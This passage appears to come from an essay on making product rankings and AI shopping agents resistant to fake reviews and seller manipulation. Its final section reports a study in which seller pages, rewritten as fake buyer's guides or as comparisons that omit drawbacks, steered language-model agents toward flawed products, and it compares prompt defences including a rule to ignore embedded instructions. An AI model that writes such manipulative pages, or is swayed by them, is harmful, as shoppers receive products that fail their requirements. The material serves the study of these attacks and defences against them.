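| Count as a third | 4.24 | 4.34 |
| Delete | 4.21 | 4.38 |

Deleting flagged reviews brings the rating closest to the truth when false alarms fall evenly across genuine reviews, but leaves it further off than no filter would when they fall on complaints. The last column shows an extreme case, but unverified reviews on Trustpilot averaged about a star lower than verified ones, so a filter that treats unverified accounts as suspicious will remove many complaints. Down-weighting flagged reviews helps less in the first case and does less harm in the second, so it suits a platform that doesn't know which genuine reviews its filter wrongly flags.

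A buyer agent can use ratings and also read all 1,000 reviews, which few people would do, so a suspect review that stays available doesn't crowd out a better one. If the suspect review describes a leaking lid, the agent can check whether verified buyers mention the same fault, but it loses that lead if the platform deletes the review.

But an outside agent sees mostly text, the weakest of the signals. Only the platform can see that forty reviewers of one bottle also reviewed the same nine phone chargers. This is a good reason for the platform to label suspicious reviews with the reason for suspicion, such as "no verified purchase" or "shares many reviewers with suspected products". The label "possibly AI-written" alone would encourage the agent to discount honest people. None of these studies gave labelled reviews to a buyer agent, which might ignore the labels or treat every flagged review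 as a lie.

Fraudsters can also use labels to see which reviews escaped detection. This is a serious drawback for text detection because a seller can keep rewriting a review until it is no longer labeled. It matters less for network detection because a seller who knows why the reviews were labeled still has to find new reviewers.

Amos and colleagues favour something close to Yelp's approach, which removes suspect reviews from the main display but keeps them accessible. For agents, a platform would leave flagged reviews out of the summary, give them little or no weight in the rating, and supply their text separately, labelled as suspect. Deletion makes more sense when the evidence is direct, such as a seller's request for fake reviews in a Facebook group.

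He and colleagues advise platforms to move suspected products down the search results instead of banning them. A large enough demotion cancels the profit from fake reviews, and an honest seller demoted by mistake loses some sales but not the whole business. Bans would also give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals to get them thrown off the platform. Demotion doesn't remove that incentive, but it makes the attack less rewarding.

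## How much accuracy must a manipulation-resistant recommender give up?

A recommender can limit the harm from fake ratings, without identifying them, by giving every new rater very little influence and increasing it only as the rater's ratings prove useful. This also discards much of the information in genuine newcomers' ratings. The resulting loss of accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake identities the recommender has to withstand, but no equally robust recommender can avoid it.

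### Influence that each rater has to earn

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm called the Influence Limiter. For one shopper, the target, it works as follows:

1. Before a new rating arrives, the recommender notes its prediction of how much the target will like the item.
2. The new rating would move that prediction. The limiter applies only as much of the move as the rater's current limit allows.
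3. If the target later rates the item, the recommender checks whether the move made its prediction better or worse, and credits or debits the rater by that amount.
4. The limiter sets the rater's next limit so that the most harm the next rating could do is no more than the rater's net credit so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

Suppose the recommender gives a water bottle a 50% chance of pleasing the target, and a rating from a new account would raise that to 80%. The error is the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, where 1 means the bottle pleased the target and 0 means it didn't. If the bottle disappoints, the full move would raise the error from 0.25 to 0.64, adding 0.39 of harm. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the new account's allowance for harm is 0.001, so the limiter lets the prediction rise only to 50.1%. If the target likes the bottle, the allowance nearly doubles. If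 every prediction starts at 50% and the account is always right, ten ratings raise its allowance enough for the eleventh to count in full.

Each account can do at most c/n more harm than good, so n accounts can do at most c of net harm. Resnick and Sami call a recommender *(n, c)-robust* if an attacker with up to n fake identities can do at most c of immediate damage, summed over all items. The limiter achieves this under mild technical assumptions about the attack, whatever the share of honest raters. A fake account gains little by copying other people's ratings, because a rating that matches the recommender's current prediction barely changes it and earns almost no credit.

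### Why newcomers have to wait

Resnick and Sami prove that the limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) of information from each genuine rater. This bound covers everything the person ever rates, so it does not grow as they rate more. With c = 1, the natural logarithm is 6.9 for a thousand fake identities and 13.8 for a million, so planning for a thousand times as many fakes only doubles the loss. In the water bottle example, the account would need 20 correct ratings instead of 10 before its opinion counted in full.

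In the worst case, any (n, c)-robust recommender provably must discard on the order of log(n/c) units of information from each genuine rater. This lower bound is within a constant factor of the upper bound, so a better algorithm could reduce the loss somewhat but couldn't change its logarithmic growth in n/c.

The proof uses attackers who guess at random. In a simplified version, if a thousand accounts guess whether the target will like each item, about one of them will be right ten times in a row. The recommender can't tell that account from an expert with the same record. If it gave full weight to anyone with ten correct ratings, it would give full weight to nearly a thousand of a million guessers. To let through only about one, it has to require 20 correct ratings from everyone, including the expert.

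Because the logarithm keeps growing, a recommender could withstand an unlimited number of fake identities only by ignoring genuine raters completely. A platform that wants to learn from ratings therefore has to make accounts cost something. If an attacker has $10,000, raising the cost of an account from 10 cents to $10 cuts the number of fakes they can buy from 100,000 to 1,000. In the simplified count, a genuine rater then waits for 10 correct ratings instead of 17.

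The platform also has to guess how large an attack to expect, and guessing too low is much worse than guessing too high. Planning for a million fakes when only a thousand arrive makes each genuine rater wait for ten more ratings than necessary. If the platform plans for a thousand and a million arrive, each fake still gets an allowance of 0.001, so together they can do 1,000 units of damage instead of one.

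But most shoppers take a long time to give even ten ratings. Someone who reviews three products and then stops will never have much influence, however accurate the reviews are. The total loss looks small because it is logarithmic, but it can be nearly everything an occasional reviewer had to contribute.

### Limited damage can still be profitable

Resnick and Sami argue that limiting the damage attackers can do removes their incentive to attack. But their bound concerns the recommender's net error, while a seller cares about the sales of one product. A fake account could rate forty phone chargers accurately, then use the credit it earned to praise a bottle that warps in the dishwasher. The recommender's predictions would be no worse overall, but the seller would still make the sale and an honest rival would lose it.

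The limiter does make this attack harder, because the account has to supply forty useful ratings first. If the platform accepts ratings only from verified buyers, the attacker also has to buy forty chargers. A fixed cap on how much any account can affect a single item would prevent the attacker from saving up credit, but it would also permanently restrict the most reliable raters. Resnick and Sami let the limit grow so that the recommender would lose less genuine information.

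The bound also covers only one target, or one group whose members all receive the same recommendations. If a store tracks a million shoppers separately, an attacker can do up to c damage to each of them. Treating them as one group would reduce the total damage and let the store learn about raters faster, but everyone would get the same recommendations.

### Easier to fool and no more accurate

The lower bound measures how much accuracy a robust recommender loses compared with one that makes full use of genuine ratings. Many real recommenders don't come close to full use, so a better design can sometimes improve robustness without reducing accuracy.

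*Collaborative filtering* recommends products that similar people liked. A nearest-neighbour algorithm finds the users whose past ratings best match the shopper's and averages their opinions. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, construct an attack from which such an algorithm never recovers. For each honest profile, the attacker creates a fake one that copies its ratings and adds false ratings for the products it left unrated. The fakes match the shopper as well as the honest profiles do, however many products the shopper rates. For every other product, a third of the best-matching profiles give a false rating.

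Algorithms that Yan and Van Roy call *linear* do better. A linear algorithm's predictions are a weighted average of those it would make from the honest profiles alone and those it would make from the fake ones alone. The profiles aren't labelled honest or fake, but each rating the shopper gives shifts weight towards the part that predicted it better. Suppose a tenth of the profiles are fake, and the honest part gives each of the shopper's ratings twice the probability that the fake part does. The odds in favour of the honest part start at 9 to 1 and double with each rating, so after five ratings they are 288 to 1.

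If a share r of the profiles is fake and the shopper has rated k products, the bound is:

average distortion ≤ √( ln(1/(1 − r)) / 2k )

Distortion is the root-mean-square change in the predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the recommender predicts whether someone will like a product, the bound on distortion also limits how much the share of correct predictions can fall. In Yan and Van Roy's example, a recommender is right 80% of the time without manipulation. If 10% of the profiles are fake, it can stay right at least 75% of the time by asking each new shopper to rate about 21 products before it recommends anything. By the same formula, it would need about 139 ratings from each new shopper if half the profiles were fake.

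The test compared three algorithms on 200,000 ratings of 500 films by 5,000 Netflix users. Fake profiles, which gave top marks to half the films and otherwise imitated ordinary users, made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training profiles. A linear algorithm and a closely related one stayed within the bound. The nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it, and for users with long rating histories it was also the least accurate of the three when there were no fakes. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own recommender, so the test doesn't show whether a state-of-the-art recommender could become robust without losing accuracy.

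The bound is also an average over products, so it protects less well against a seller who promotes only one. With 10% fake profiles, it would allow one product's prediction to shift by as much as 0.23, almost a full star on a five-star scale, if the other predictions didn't change. Collecting more ratings from the shopper doesn't lower that figure.

### When shoppers rarely meet the same reviewer twice

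The Influence Limiter learns about a rater only when that person repeatedly rates things the target also rates, which seldom happens in a large store. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol for a community where only a few people know anything about each decision.

In each round, someone proposes that a user deal with a particular merchant, and the protocol sets the probability that the deal goes ahead. It starts by allowing every deal and adjusts the probabilities as users report how their deals turned out. Honest users do nearly as well as if they had known in advance which merchants were worth dealing with. In the version published in 2016, Christiano stresses that this works even when most users are malicious. The guarantee also holds for every group of honest users at once, so people with incompatible tastes can share the same system.

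If each user makes k decisions, each dishonest user can cause honest users a total loss of at most the order of k^(2/3). Christiano proves that no protocol can always keep this loss below the order of √k. With eight times as many decisions, the upper bound quadruples, so the bound per decision halves. But the damage rises in proportion to the number of fake accounts. Christiano's limit per fake identity is weaker than what earlier work achieved, but the protocol doesn't need repeated advice from the same people.

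The protocol can only accept or reject a deal that someone has already proposed. Christiano notes that this makes it a poor model for choosing among hundreds of merchants who sell the same item, which a buyer agent often has to do. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) covers that choice. It compares honest users' results with those of the best single rule for picking merchants, chosen with hindsight. The extra loss per user is roughly on the order of √(kα), where α is the share of users who are manipulative.

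This bound offers little protection until each user has made at least a handful of decisions. It becomes much tighter if the platform knows who is connected to whom, for example through a social network, because α then becomes the share of honest users' contacts who are manipulative. If a tenth of all accounts are manipulative but only one in a thousand of honest users' contacts are, the bound falls to a tenth of its former size. Persuading honest people to befriend fake accounts is harder than opening them, so the platform can make fake accounts less useful without charging honest users, although it needs their social data.

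### Letting many small recommenders vote

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) works with any existing recommender. It repeatedly draws a small random group of users, builds a separate recommender from each group's ratings, and recommends the items these recommenders pick most often. If there are few fake users, many groups contain none, so the attack doesn't affect the recommenders built from those groups.

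Jia and colleagues call a recommender *(e, r)-provably robust* for a user if at least r of the items it would normally recommend stay on the list when an attacker adds up to e fake users. The attacker may know the algorithm and everyone's ratings, and the fake users may rate as many items as they like.

Accuracy fell only slightly. For recommendations made without an attack, the table shows the share of each user's top ten films that the user had rated but the researchers had held back.

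| Film ratings and underlying algorithm | Ordinary recommender | With PORE |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ratings, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 ratings, Bayesian ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 1 million ratings, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 1 million ratings, Bayesian ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These results come from larger groups than the researchers used in most of their robustness tests, though they report that group size made little difference to accuracy. Their method needed much more computing than an ordinary system because they normally built 100,000 recommenders instead of one.

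PORE's guarantee also weakens quickly as fake users join. The smaller dataset has 943 users, and the standard group size is 200. With five fake users, about 30% of groups contain no fakes, and with ten, only about 9% do. Smaller groups would withstand more fakes, but groups that are too small make the recommendations worse. When a large share of users are fake, the guaranteed number of unaffected items can fall to zero.

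Jia and colleagues leave attacks that promote a particular item to future work. If PORE guarantees that seven of ten recommendations will survive an attack, a seller can still try to take one of the other three places. A guarantee covering only the top choice would stop this, and an agent that buys one product needs such a guarantee. But in tests of PORE, the guaranteed accuracy fell faster for shorter lists.

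PORE can therefore give up almost no accuracy without contradicting Resnick and Sami's lower bound, because it withstands far fewer fake users and its guarantee still holds if the attacker changes part of the list.

Newer recommenders may consist of several AI agents that exchange information, which gives attackers other ways to attack the system. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) studies attacks in which malicious agents spread bias, extract private data or exhaust the system's resources, and how the connections between agents affect the outcome. Limiting the weight of each rating would not by itself prevent someone from extracting private data.

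### From ratings to sellers' claims

These theories concern ratings, but a buyer agent also has to decide how far to trust what sellers write. The Influence Limiter's basic idea could apply here too. Suppose an agent gives a bottle a 50% chance of pleasing the shopper when the listing omits its dishwasher claim and an 80% chance when the listing includes it. The agent's operator could run the agent both ways and blend the two estimates, so that a claim from an unknown seller raised the estimate only slightly. This would also limit the effect of empty praise, and the operator wouldn't need to know why the wording worked. But testing each claim separately would require 50 extra runs for ten listings with five claims each, and it could miss some of the claims' influence because claims can affect one another.

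The operator would also need to find out whether each claim was true. A bottle may take months to warp, and a low rating doesn't show whether the buyer disliked the lid, the colour or how the bottle held up in the dishwasher. The platform could ask buyers about specific claims or record the reasons for returns, but an outside agent usually can't see those records.

The platform never observes some outcomes. If a fake review persuades the agent to reject a good bottle, nobody buys it through that agent, so no buyer's experience shows that the review was false, and the reviewer loses no credit. An honest new seller faces a similar problem, because an agent that ignores its claims may never buy the product and discover that they were true. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias among the problems still to solve. The platform could learn more by recommending a few unproven products,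 but some shoppers would receive bad ones.

The Influence Limiter also counts only immediate damage. A fake rating may barely change today's prediction but alter which shoppers the recommender treats as similar, and so distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat because an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily work out the later effects. A seller's text could similarly distort the later choices of an agent with a memory. For example, a buying guide that persuades the agent to look for a particular coating could favour the seller in every later search, even if the shopper bought nothing that day.

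Small honest sellers would probably lose the most from such a system. A firm whose only product is a bottle may make only five claims that buyers can check, too few to earn full trust in the earlier example. Even if fifty buyers confirmed that the bottle survives the dishwasher, that would be little evidence that the firm's next claim was true. A large seller could earn trust with hundreds of accurate claims about cheap products, then use that trust to pass off a false claim about an expensive one.

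## When should a ranking deliberately rely less on what sellers can change?

A ranking should give a signal less weight than the data seem to justify when sellers change the signal in response to the ranking and differ in how able or willing they are to do so. Unlike the Influence Limiter, which restricts how much each new rater counts, this adjustment applies to a whole kind of evidence, whoever supplies it.

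*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) works out when to rely less on data that people can manipulate, in cases such as search rankings, credit scores and Amazon's reviews. In the accounting used so far, putting less weight on what sellers can change reduces the extra sales that manipulation brings.

### Gaming falls faster than the weight

Suppose product quality q varies between sellers with variance 1. The platform can't see quality, but it sees a signal, such as a rating, and multiplies it by a weight b to get a score. Sellers also differ in gaming ability g, which covers skill, money and lack of scruple. It too has variance 1 and is unrelated to quality. A seller inflates its signal more when the signal counts for more, so:

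signal = q + b × g

score = b × signal = b × q + b² × g

The platform wants the score to match quality. The average squared gap between them is:

error = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the credit that good products fail to get, and the second is the credit that goes to gaming. This is Frankel and Kartik's model with its manipulability parameter set to 1. The average level of gaming drops out because the platform can subtract it from everyone's score, leaving only the differences between sellers.

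Halving the weight on a feature that sellers can change halves the credit it gives for quality but cuts the credit it gives for gaming to a quarter, because sellers game it half as much and the remaining gaming counts half as much.

| Rule | Weight b | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1 |
| Trust data collected before anyone gamed | 1 | 1 |
| Retrain on gamed data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.318 |
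| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.289 |

Before sellers game the signal, it equals quality, so a naive platform gives it full weight. Once sellers respond, the ranking is no better than one that ignores the signal. If the platform keeps re-estimating the weight from the latest data, the weight moves from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at 0.68. That weight is the best fit to the data it produces, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit but reduces gaming. Lowering it to 0.65 achieves more than half of the possible improvement.

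Commitment reduces the error by only 9% here. It helps more if sellers of bad products game more. This is likely, since the warping water bottle's seller had the most to gain from fake reviews. With a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming ability, the retrained weight is 0.76 and the best weight is 0.56, and committing cuts the error from 0.53 to 0.43. If such gaming is mild, the best weight can exceed 1, because bad products' inflated signals narrow the visible quality gap and the score has to widen it again. But Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always below the weight retraining reaches.

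If nobody gamed the ranking, a weight of 0.59 would make it substantially less accurate, with an error of 0.168 instead of zero. Full weight is better than 0.59 if gaming is less than about 44% as strong as in the example.

Honest sellers can still benefit from the lower weight. For example, a seller whose product is one unit better than average but whose gaming ability is one unit below average should score 1. It scores 0 at full weight, the same as an average seller, and 0.24 at a weight of 0.59.

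### What "weight" means when the agent buys one product

If a ranking uses only one signal, multiplying every score by 0.59 leaves the order unchanged. An agent that always buys the top product would make the same choices, and sellers would have the same reason to game the signal. The lower weight helps only if it makes sales respond less to the signal. The platform can do this by relying more on other evidence, or by spreading recommendations among products with similar scores.

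Another assumption of the model is that gaming never helps the buyer. But a rewrite that adds a true and relevant fact is useful, and a platform that puts little weight on listing text gives honest sellers little reason to add such facts. Frankel and Kartik note that the best weight is higher if the platform wants to encourage this effort.

AI writing tools might reduce the problem by making sellers equally good at optimizing text, since only differences in how well sellers game the ranking distort it. But this works only while sellers can inflate their claims further. In Tang and colleagues' collapsed market, nearly every tool claimed to do what the best one did, so the descriptions no longer distinguished them.

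### Why the lower weight is hard to keep

Suppose the platform has committed to a weight of 0.59. An analyst compares the posted signals with how products turned out and finds that a weight of 0.74 would have reduced the error in predicting quality from 0.289 to 0.258. A short trial would probably confirm this, because sellers wouldn't have time to react. If the platform then adopts 0.74, sellers game the signals more and the error rises to 0.37. Further retraining lowers it to 0.318, which is still worse than the original 0.289, even though each change looked like an improvement in the data available at the time.

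Competition makes commitment even harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data while its rivals use it fully makes worse loans. The same should hold for the operator of a small buyer agent. If the agent handles 2% of purchases, sellers won't write differently because of its policy, so the operator loses accuracy and gets almost none of the benefit. Amazon, which runs both the store and the agent, can change what sellers do.

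### A trial with 1,557 phone users in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested this idea on real people in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They built a smartphone app modelled on those of Kenyan lenders, who base loan sizes on how applicants use their phones. The app paid people according to what their phone use implied about them, such as whether they had a high income.

To build a rule that anticipates gaming, the researchers needed to know how easily people could change each behaviour:

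1. In control weeks, the app recorded normal phone use and offered no reward for changing it.
2. In other weeks, it offered each person a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call.
3. The researchers estimated the cost of faking each behaviour from how much it changed per cent offered. Outgoing calls were about 14 times as costly to fake as outgoing texts.
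4. They then chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to those same weights.

The fourth step distinguishes the robust rule from a standard one, which assumes that behaviour will stay the same. The standard method was LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors. Each rule could use at most three behaviours. When predicting income, the robust rule put 73% less weight on outgoing texts than LASSO did, but only 13% less on outgoing calls. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to fake.

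People also differed in how easily they could game the rules, as Frankel and Kartik's argument requires. Gaming them was twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th.

In the final stage, participants saw offers such as a reward of up to 1,000 shillings for using their phones the way people with high incomes do. Some learned nothing more, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The table shows the typical gap (the root-mean-square error) between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

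| Rule | No reward for gaming | Reward, rule secret | Reward, rule published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When the rules were public, the robust rule had an 11% smaller error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was too small to be conclusive. In the control weeks, the robust rule lost about 2% in accuracy.

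Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23% compared with keeping it secret. Publishing the robust rule instead reduced that increase to 9.3%, but keeping the standard rule secret was still more accurate.

The trial was an easier test than a marketplace would be. Participants could earn only about $10 in a week and had no consultants, while a seller can experiment for months. Phone use also explained under 3% of the variation in income, so even a perfect defence could have preserved little accuracy.

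The researchers also simulated repeated retraining with their estimated costs. The retrained rule came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than a rule that was never retrained.

### Setting the bar above the real requirement

Some decisions are yes or no, such as whether a bottle gets a "dishwasher-safe" badge. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study how to design a test when the person being tested can falsify its inputs.

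Suppose a platform wants to give a badge to bottles that survive 100 dishwasher cycles, but relies on figures that sellers submit. If the badge is worth $1,000 to a seller and each cycle of exaggeration costs $20 in doctored tests and legal risk, sellers will exaggerate by up to 50 cycles. The platform can then award the badge to all the bottles that last at least 100 cycles, and no others, by setting the bar at 150. Claiming 150 would cost the seller of a 100-cycle bottle $1,000, which the badge just covers, but would cost the seller of a 99-cycle bottle $1,020.

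This works only because adequate sellers lie. A seller who truthfully reports that a bottle lasts 120 cycles falls short of the bar. Perez-Richet and Skreta's version reduces the harm by giving honest reports below the bar some chance of approval, which would be 40% for this bottle. It still severely harms honest sellers, the ones a platform should most want to keep.

If exaggeration is cheaper, even requiring the highest possible score can't keep bad products out. If each faked cycle costs $5 and the test stops at 200 cycles, the maker of a 99-cycle bottle could fake a perfect result for $505. To make that unprofitable, the platform has to give the bottle the badge about half the time when its maker reports honestly. Giving out some undeserved badges harms buyers less than letting every such bottle get one through faked results, but a platform would struggle to explain this to a buyer whose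 bottle has warped.

When sellers can falsify information freely, the platform cannot learn anything from any test. It also learns nothing from cheap talk, and an unsupported claim in a listing is close to cheap talk.

### Random rules and secret rules

A platform can also make the payoff from gaming uncertain. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study a decision-maker who publishes several rules and draws one at random for each decision. People know the rules and the odds, but not which rule they will face. The best mixture is never worse than the best single rule, because always using one rule is itself a mixture.

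An agent might rank bottles by reviews half the time and by returns the other half. A seller who can afford to fake only one wins at most half as often, so faking may no longer be profitable. In one of Geary and Gouk's constructed examples, mixing two rules cut the error rate from 43% to 34%. On three real datasets, mixing two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees helped little.

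Randomness can also hurt shoppers and honest sellers. Two shoppers with the same request may get different bottles, one of them worse, and an honest seller with a good return record but few reviews loses whenever the agent draws the review rule. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, weigh such losses against the benefit of less gaming, and also count what people spend on gaming as a loss.

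Secrecy is the more familiar way to create uncertainty, and it worked in Kenya, where participants who didn't know the rule changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than the right one. Geary and Gouk find that a single hidden rule can beat a published mixture when people act alone, but loses its advantage once they pool a small number of observations. Pooling doesn't undermine the mixture, because no amount of observation shows which rule comes next.

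Sellers can easily pool what they learn. A firm that optimizes listings for hundreds of clients can compare their results, and anyone can send test questions to a public shopping agent. Even one determined person can work out a hidden rule. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who studied an African lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

Secrecy can also reduce accuracy. Geary and Gouk cite work by Ghalme and colleagues in which hiding a rule caused the decision-maker considerable losses under certain assumptions. In a marketplace, a truthful seller who doesn't know that agents look for dishwasher test results may never post them.

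A platform should therefore choose weights that would still work if sellers knew them. It can then keep some details secret for extra protection, but its ranking won't fail when they leak.

### Listing text, reviews, returns and price

Frankel and Kartik suggest that the signals easiest to manipulate should lose the most weight. None of these studies measured what it costs to fake the signals a shopping agent uses, so the order below is an inference. The figures come from the $25 water bottle in earlier sections.

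| Signal | Rough cost of faking it | Weight it could bear |
|---|---|---|
| Listing text | $5 per rewrite | Little, unless evidence supports the claim |
| Number of reviews | $1 each if unverified, about $20 if verified | Moderate, for verified reviews only |
| Return rate | About $4,400 to halve a 10% rate on 1,000 orders | High, if the platform keeps the records |
| Final price | The full discount, on every sale | Full, as a price |

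A ranking can't ignore listing text entirely, because an agent needs it to tell that a product is a water bottle and not a vase. One solution is to use the text to decide which products fit the request, then rank those products using evidence that is harder to fake. A seller could still lie to get a product onto the shortlist, but exaggerating would not move the product up the list.

Fake reviews help a seller most per dollar when a product has few reviews. The agents in ACES responded to the logarithm of the review count, so going from 50 reviews to 100 helped as much as going from 500 to 1,000. At about $20 per fake review, the first increase costs $1,000 and the second $10,000. A ranking could therefore ignore differences between small counts, which would also help honest newcomers.

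To halve a 10% return rate on 1,000 orders, a seller would have to add 1,000 fake orders that nobody returns. Even if it shipped empty boxes, it would pay about $4.37 an order in tax and fees. But a rival can cheaply raise the seller's return rate by buying its bottles and returning them for a refund. Limiting how much each account's returns count would make that attack more expensive. A new product has no return history, so a platform that relies on return rates also has to give it a reasonable starting value, such as the category average.

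A low price is hard to fake if the platform charges exactly what it displays, because the seller earns less on every order. The agent has to compare final totals, since a seller can advertise $15 and add $10 for delivery. A fake shop that ships nothing can quote any price, so this reasoning applies only to sellers who deliver.

A platform could replace these guesses with measurements by using the Kenyan method. It would change the weight on one signal in randomly chosen product categories and record how much sellers changed that signal in response. Rough estimates might be enough to start with. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how easily Kenyans could change each behaviour, and the answers matched the measured difficulty only loosely. Even so, they report in an August 2026 appendix that a published income rule based on those answers would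 achieve about four fifths of the robust rule's predicted improvement, although a rule for intelligence would achieve none.

An outside buyer agent is less able to shift its weights because, without return records, much of its evidence about quality is the kind sellers can fake most easily.

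## Which choices in the buyer agent's design make it harder to sway?

The most effective defence in the experiments so far makes the agent check each product's important claims against supporting and conflicting evidence before it ranks the products. With one model, this reduced how often a manipulated page got a flawed product into the top three from 78% to 39%. But the same product got there only 8% of the time when the page was truthful, so the seller kept much of the advantage gained by manipulation. Choosing a more resistant model may help as much. Shuffling the product list counters order effects but not false claims.

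### Six hundred shopping requests and one rewritten page

For *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 shopping requests in each of six categories: meeting transcription software, baby monitors, carry-on backpacks, air purifiers, noise-cancelling headphones and office chairs. The requests contain requirements an agent can check, such as 30 hours of battery life. ChatGPT's shopping research tool found about 20 candidate products per request, along with product pages, reviews and comparisons. The researchers gave the products and vendors invented names so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the brands.

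GPT-5.5 split each request into firm requirements and softer preferences, then scored every product against them. The models under test never saw these scores. For each request, the researchers chose three products that were not among the best answers. For one of these products at a time, GPT-5.5 rewrote one seller-controlled page. The model under test then ranked all the candidates using 22 documents, of which only that page was manipulated.

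The control was a truthful rewrite with the same ten-line layout that kept the supported claims and the product's main drawback. The difference between the manipulated and truthful versions therefore comes from the manipulation, not the page's length or format. Eight of the 22 kinds of manipulation imitate things a seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide that looks independent or a comparison that leaves out the product's weak point.

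The table gives the averages for those eight. The first figure in each cell is for the truthful page and the second is for the manipulated one.

| Model | Flawed product in top three | Top pick breaks a firm requirement | A best product in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% → 80% | 17% → 76% | 71% → 68% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8% → 78% | 24% → 84% | 61% → 61% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 13% → 91% | 41% → 91% | 51% → 48% |
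| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% → 73% | 23% → 73% | 68% → 58% |

The last column barely changes for the three smaller models. The manipulated product usually ranked first and pushed the good one down slightly, so a shopper who looked at three suggestions could often still find a good product. But if the agent bought the top suggestion, the shopper usually got something that broke a firm requirement.

All four models have openly available weights, and none comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the figures may overstate how easily the best commercial agents are fooled. They still show that a model can fail badly on a task it is able to do. When the seller's page was truthful, Gemma rejected a pair of headphones because the battery lasted less than 30 hours. After the page became a "buyer's guide", Gemma ranked the same headphones first, as a "direct fit for the user's needs", and didn't mention the battery.

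### Five defences compared

Each defence changes only the instructions to the model or the form of its answer:

- Cautious instructions tell the model not to assume an important claim is true without clear support, and to stay uncertain when sources conflict.
- Reasons and citations require a short justification for each top recommendation, with the lines that support it.
- The evidence check makes the model list the claims that matter for each product, mark each as supported, contradicted, unverified or in need of checking, and only then rank.
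- Balancing tells the model to compare claims across all the documents, so that one prominent page doesn't dominate.
- Filtering tells the model to disregard any text that instructs AI systems how to rank a product.

The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three.

| Defence | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% | 72.6% |
| Cautious instructions | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% | 68.2% |
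| Reasons and citations | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 72.5% |
| Evidence check | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Balancing | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 62.9% |
| Filtering | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% | 70.2% |
| Truthful page, no defence | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4.6% |

Filtering did little because it mostly repeated an instruction already in every model's standard prompt, which was to ignore instructions inside the documents. Most of the manipulation also contained no instructions. When Wen and colleagues tested each manipulation technique separately on Gemma, text addressed to the AI got the flawed product into the top three 19% of the time, while leaving out the drawback did so 69% of the time.

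Asking the model for reasons can backfire because a seller's page is full of reasons to buy. On Gemma, it cut ranking quality by 28.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale that compares the top five with the ideal order. The flawed product appeared less often, but other unsuitable products took its place, and the share of top picks that broke a requirement rose slightly. Gemma also cited the evidence against the flawed product only 2% of the time, down from 13% with no defence. The evidence check raised this to 40%, probably because the model has to look for evidence that contradicts a claim before it has chosen a product to justify.

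A buyer agent can find the contradiction and still recommend the product. Even without a defence, DeepSeek cited the contrary evidence in 68% of cases, and it often recommended the product anyway. In one case Gemma labelled a page "seller-controlled" but still ranked that seller's office chair first, although it was over budget. A warning helps only if it changes the ranking, which suggests that software outside the model should exclude any product that fails a firm requirement. Wen and colleagues didn't try this.

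The evidence check was less effective against omissions than against false claims. On Gemma, a checklist with false claims that the product met the requirements succeeded 40% of the time with the check in place, while a selective comparison succeeded 63% of the time. The model can look up a false claim, but it can detect a missing drawback only by going through the shopper's requirements one by one and looking for evidence that the product meets each.

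The check may not be enough to deter a seller. With Qwen, manipulation raised the share of top picks that broke a requirement by 59.5 percentage points, and the check reversed 41.6 points (70%) of that increase. It reversed 49% with Gemma, 37% with DeepSeek and 24% with Devstral. In the earlier example, a seller's false claim brought in $660, against $205 in costs and expected penalties. If the check cut that seller's extra sales by the same percentages, the seller would roughly break even with Qwen but still gain about $130 with Gemma and $210 with DeepSeek. Sellers might gain more by adapting their text to a defence, since GPT-5.5 wrote these pages without trying to get past the defences.

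### The missing test on clean searches

Wen and colleagues tested the defences only on manipulated cases, so we don't know how much the defences reduce accuracy on clean cases, if at all. Testing this would take little extra work, because the researchers already had the clean cases and there were only 1,200 of them, compared with the 14,400 manipulated cases they ran for each defence on each model.

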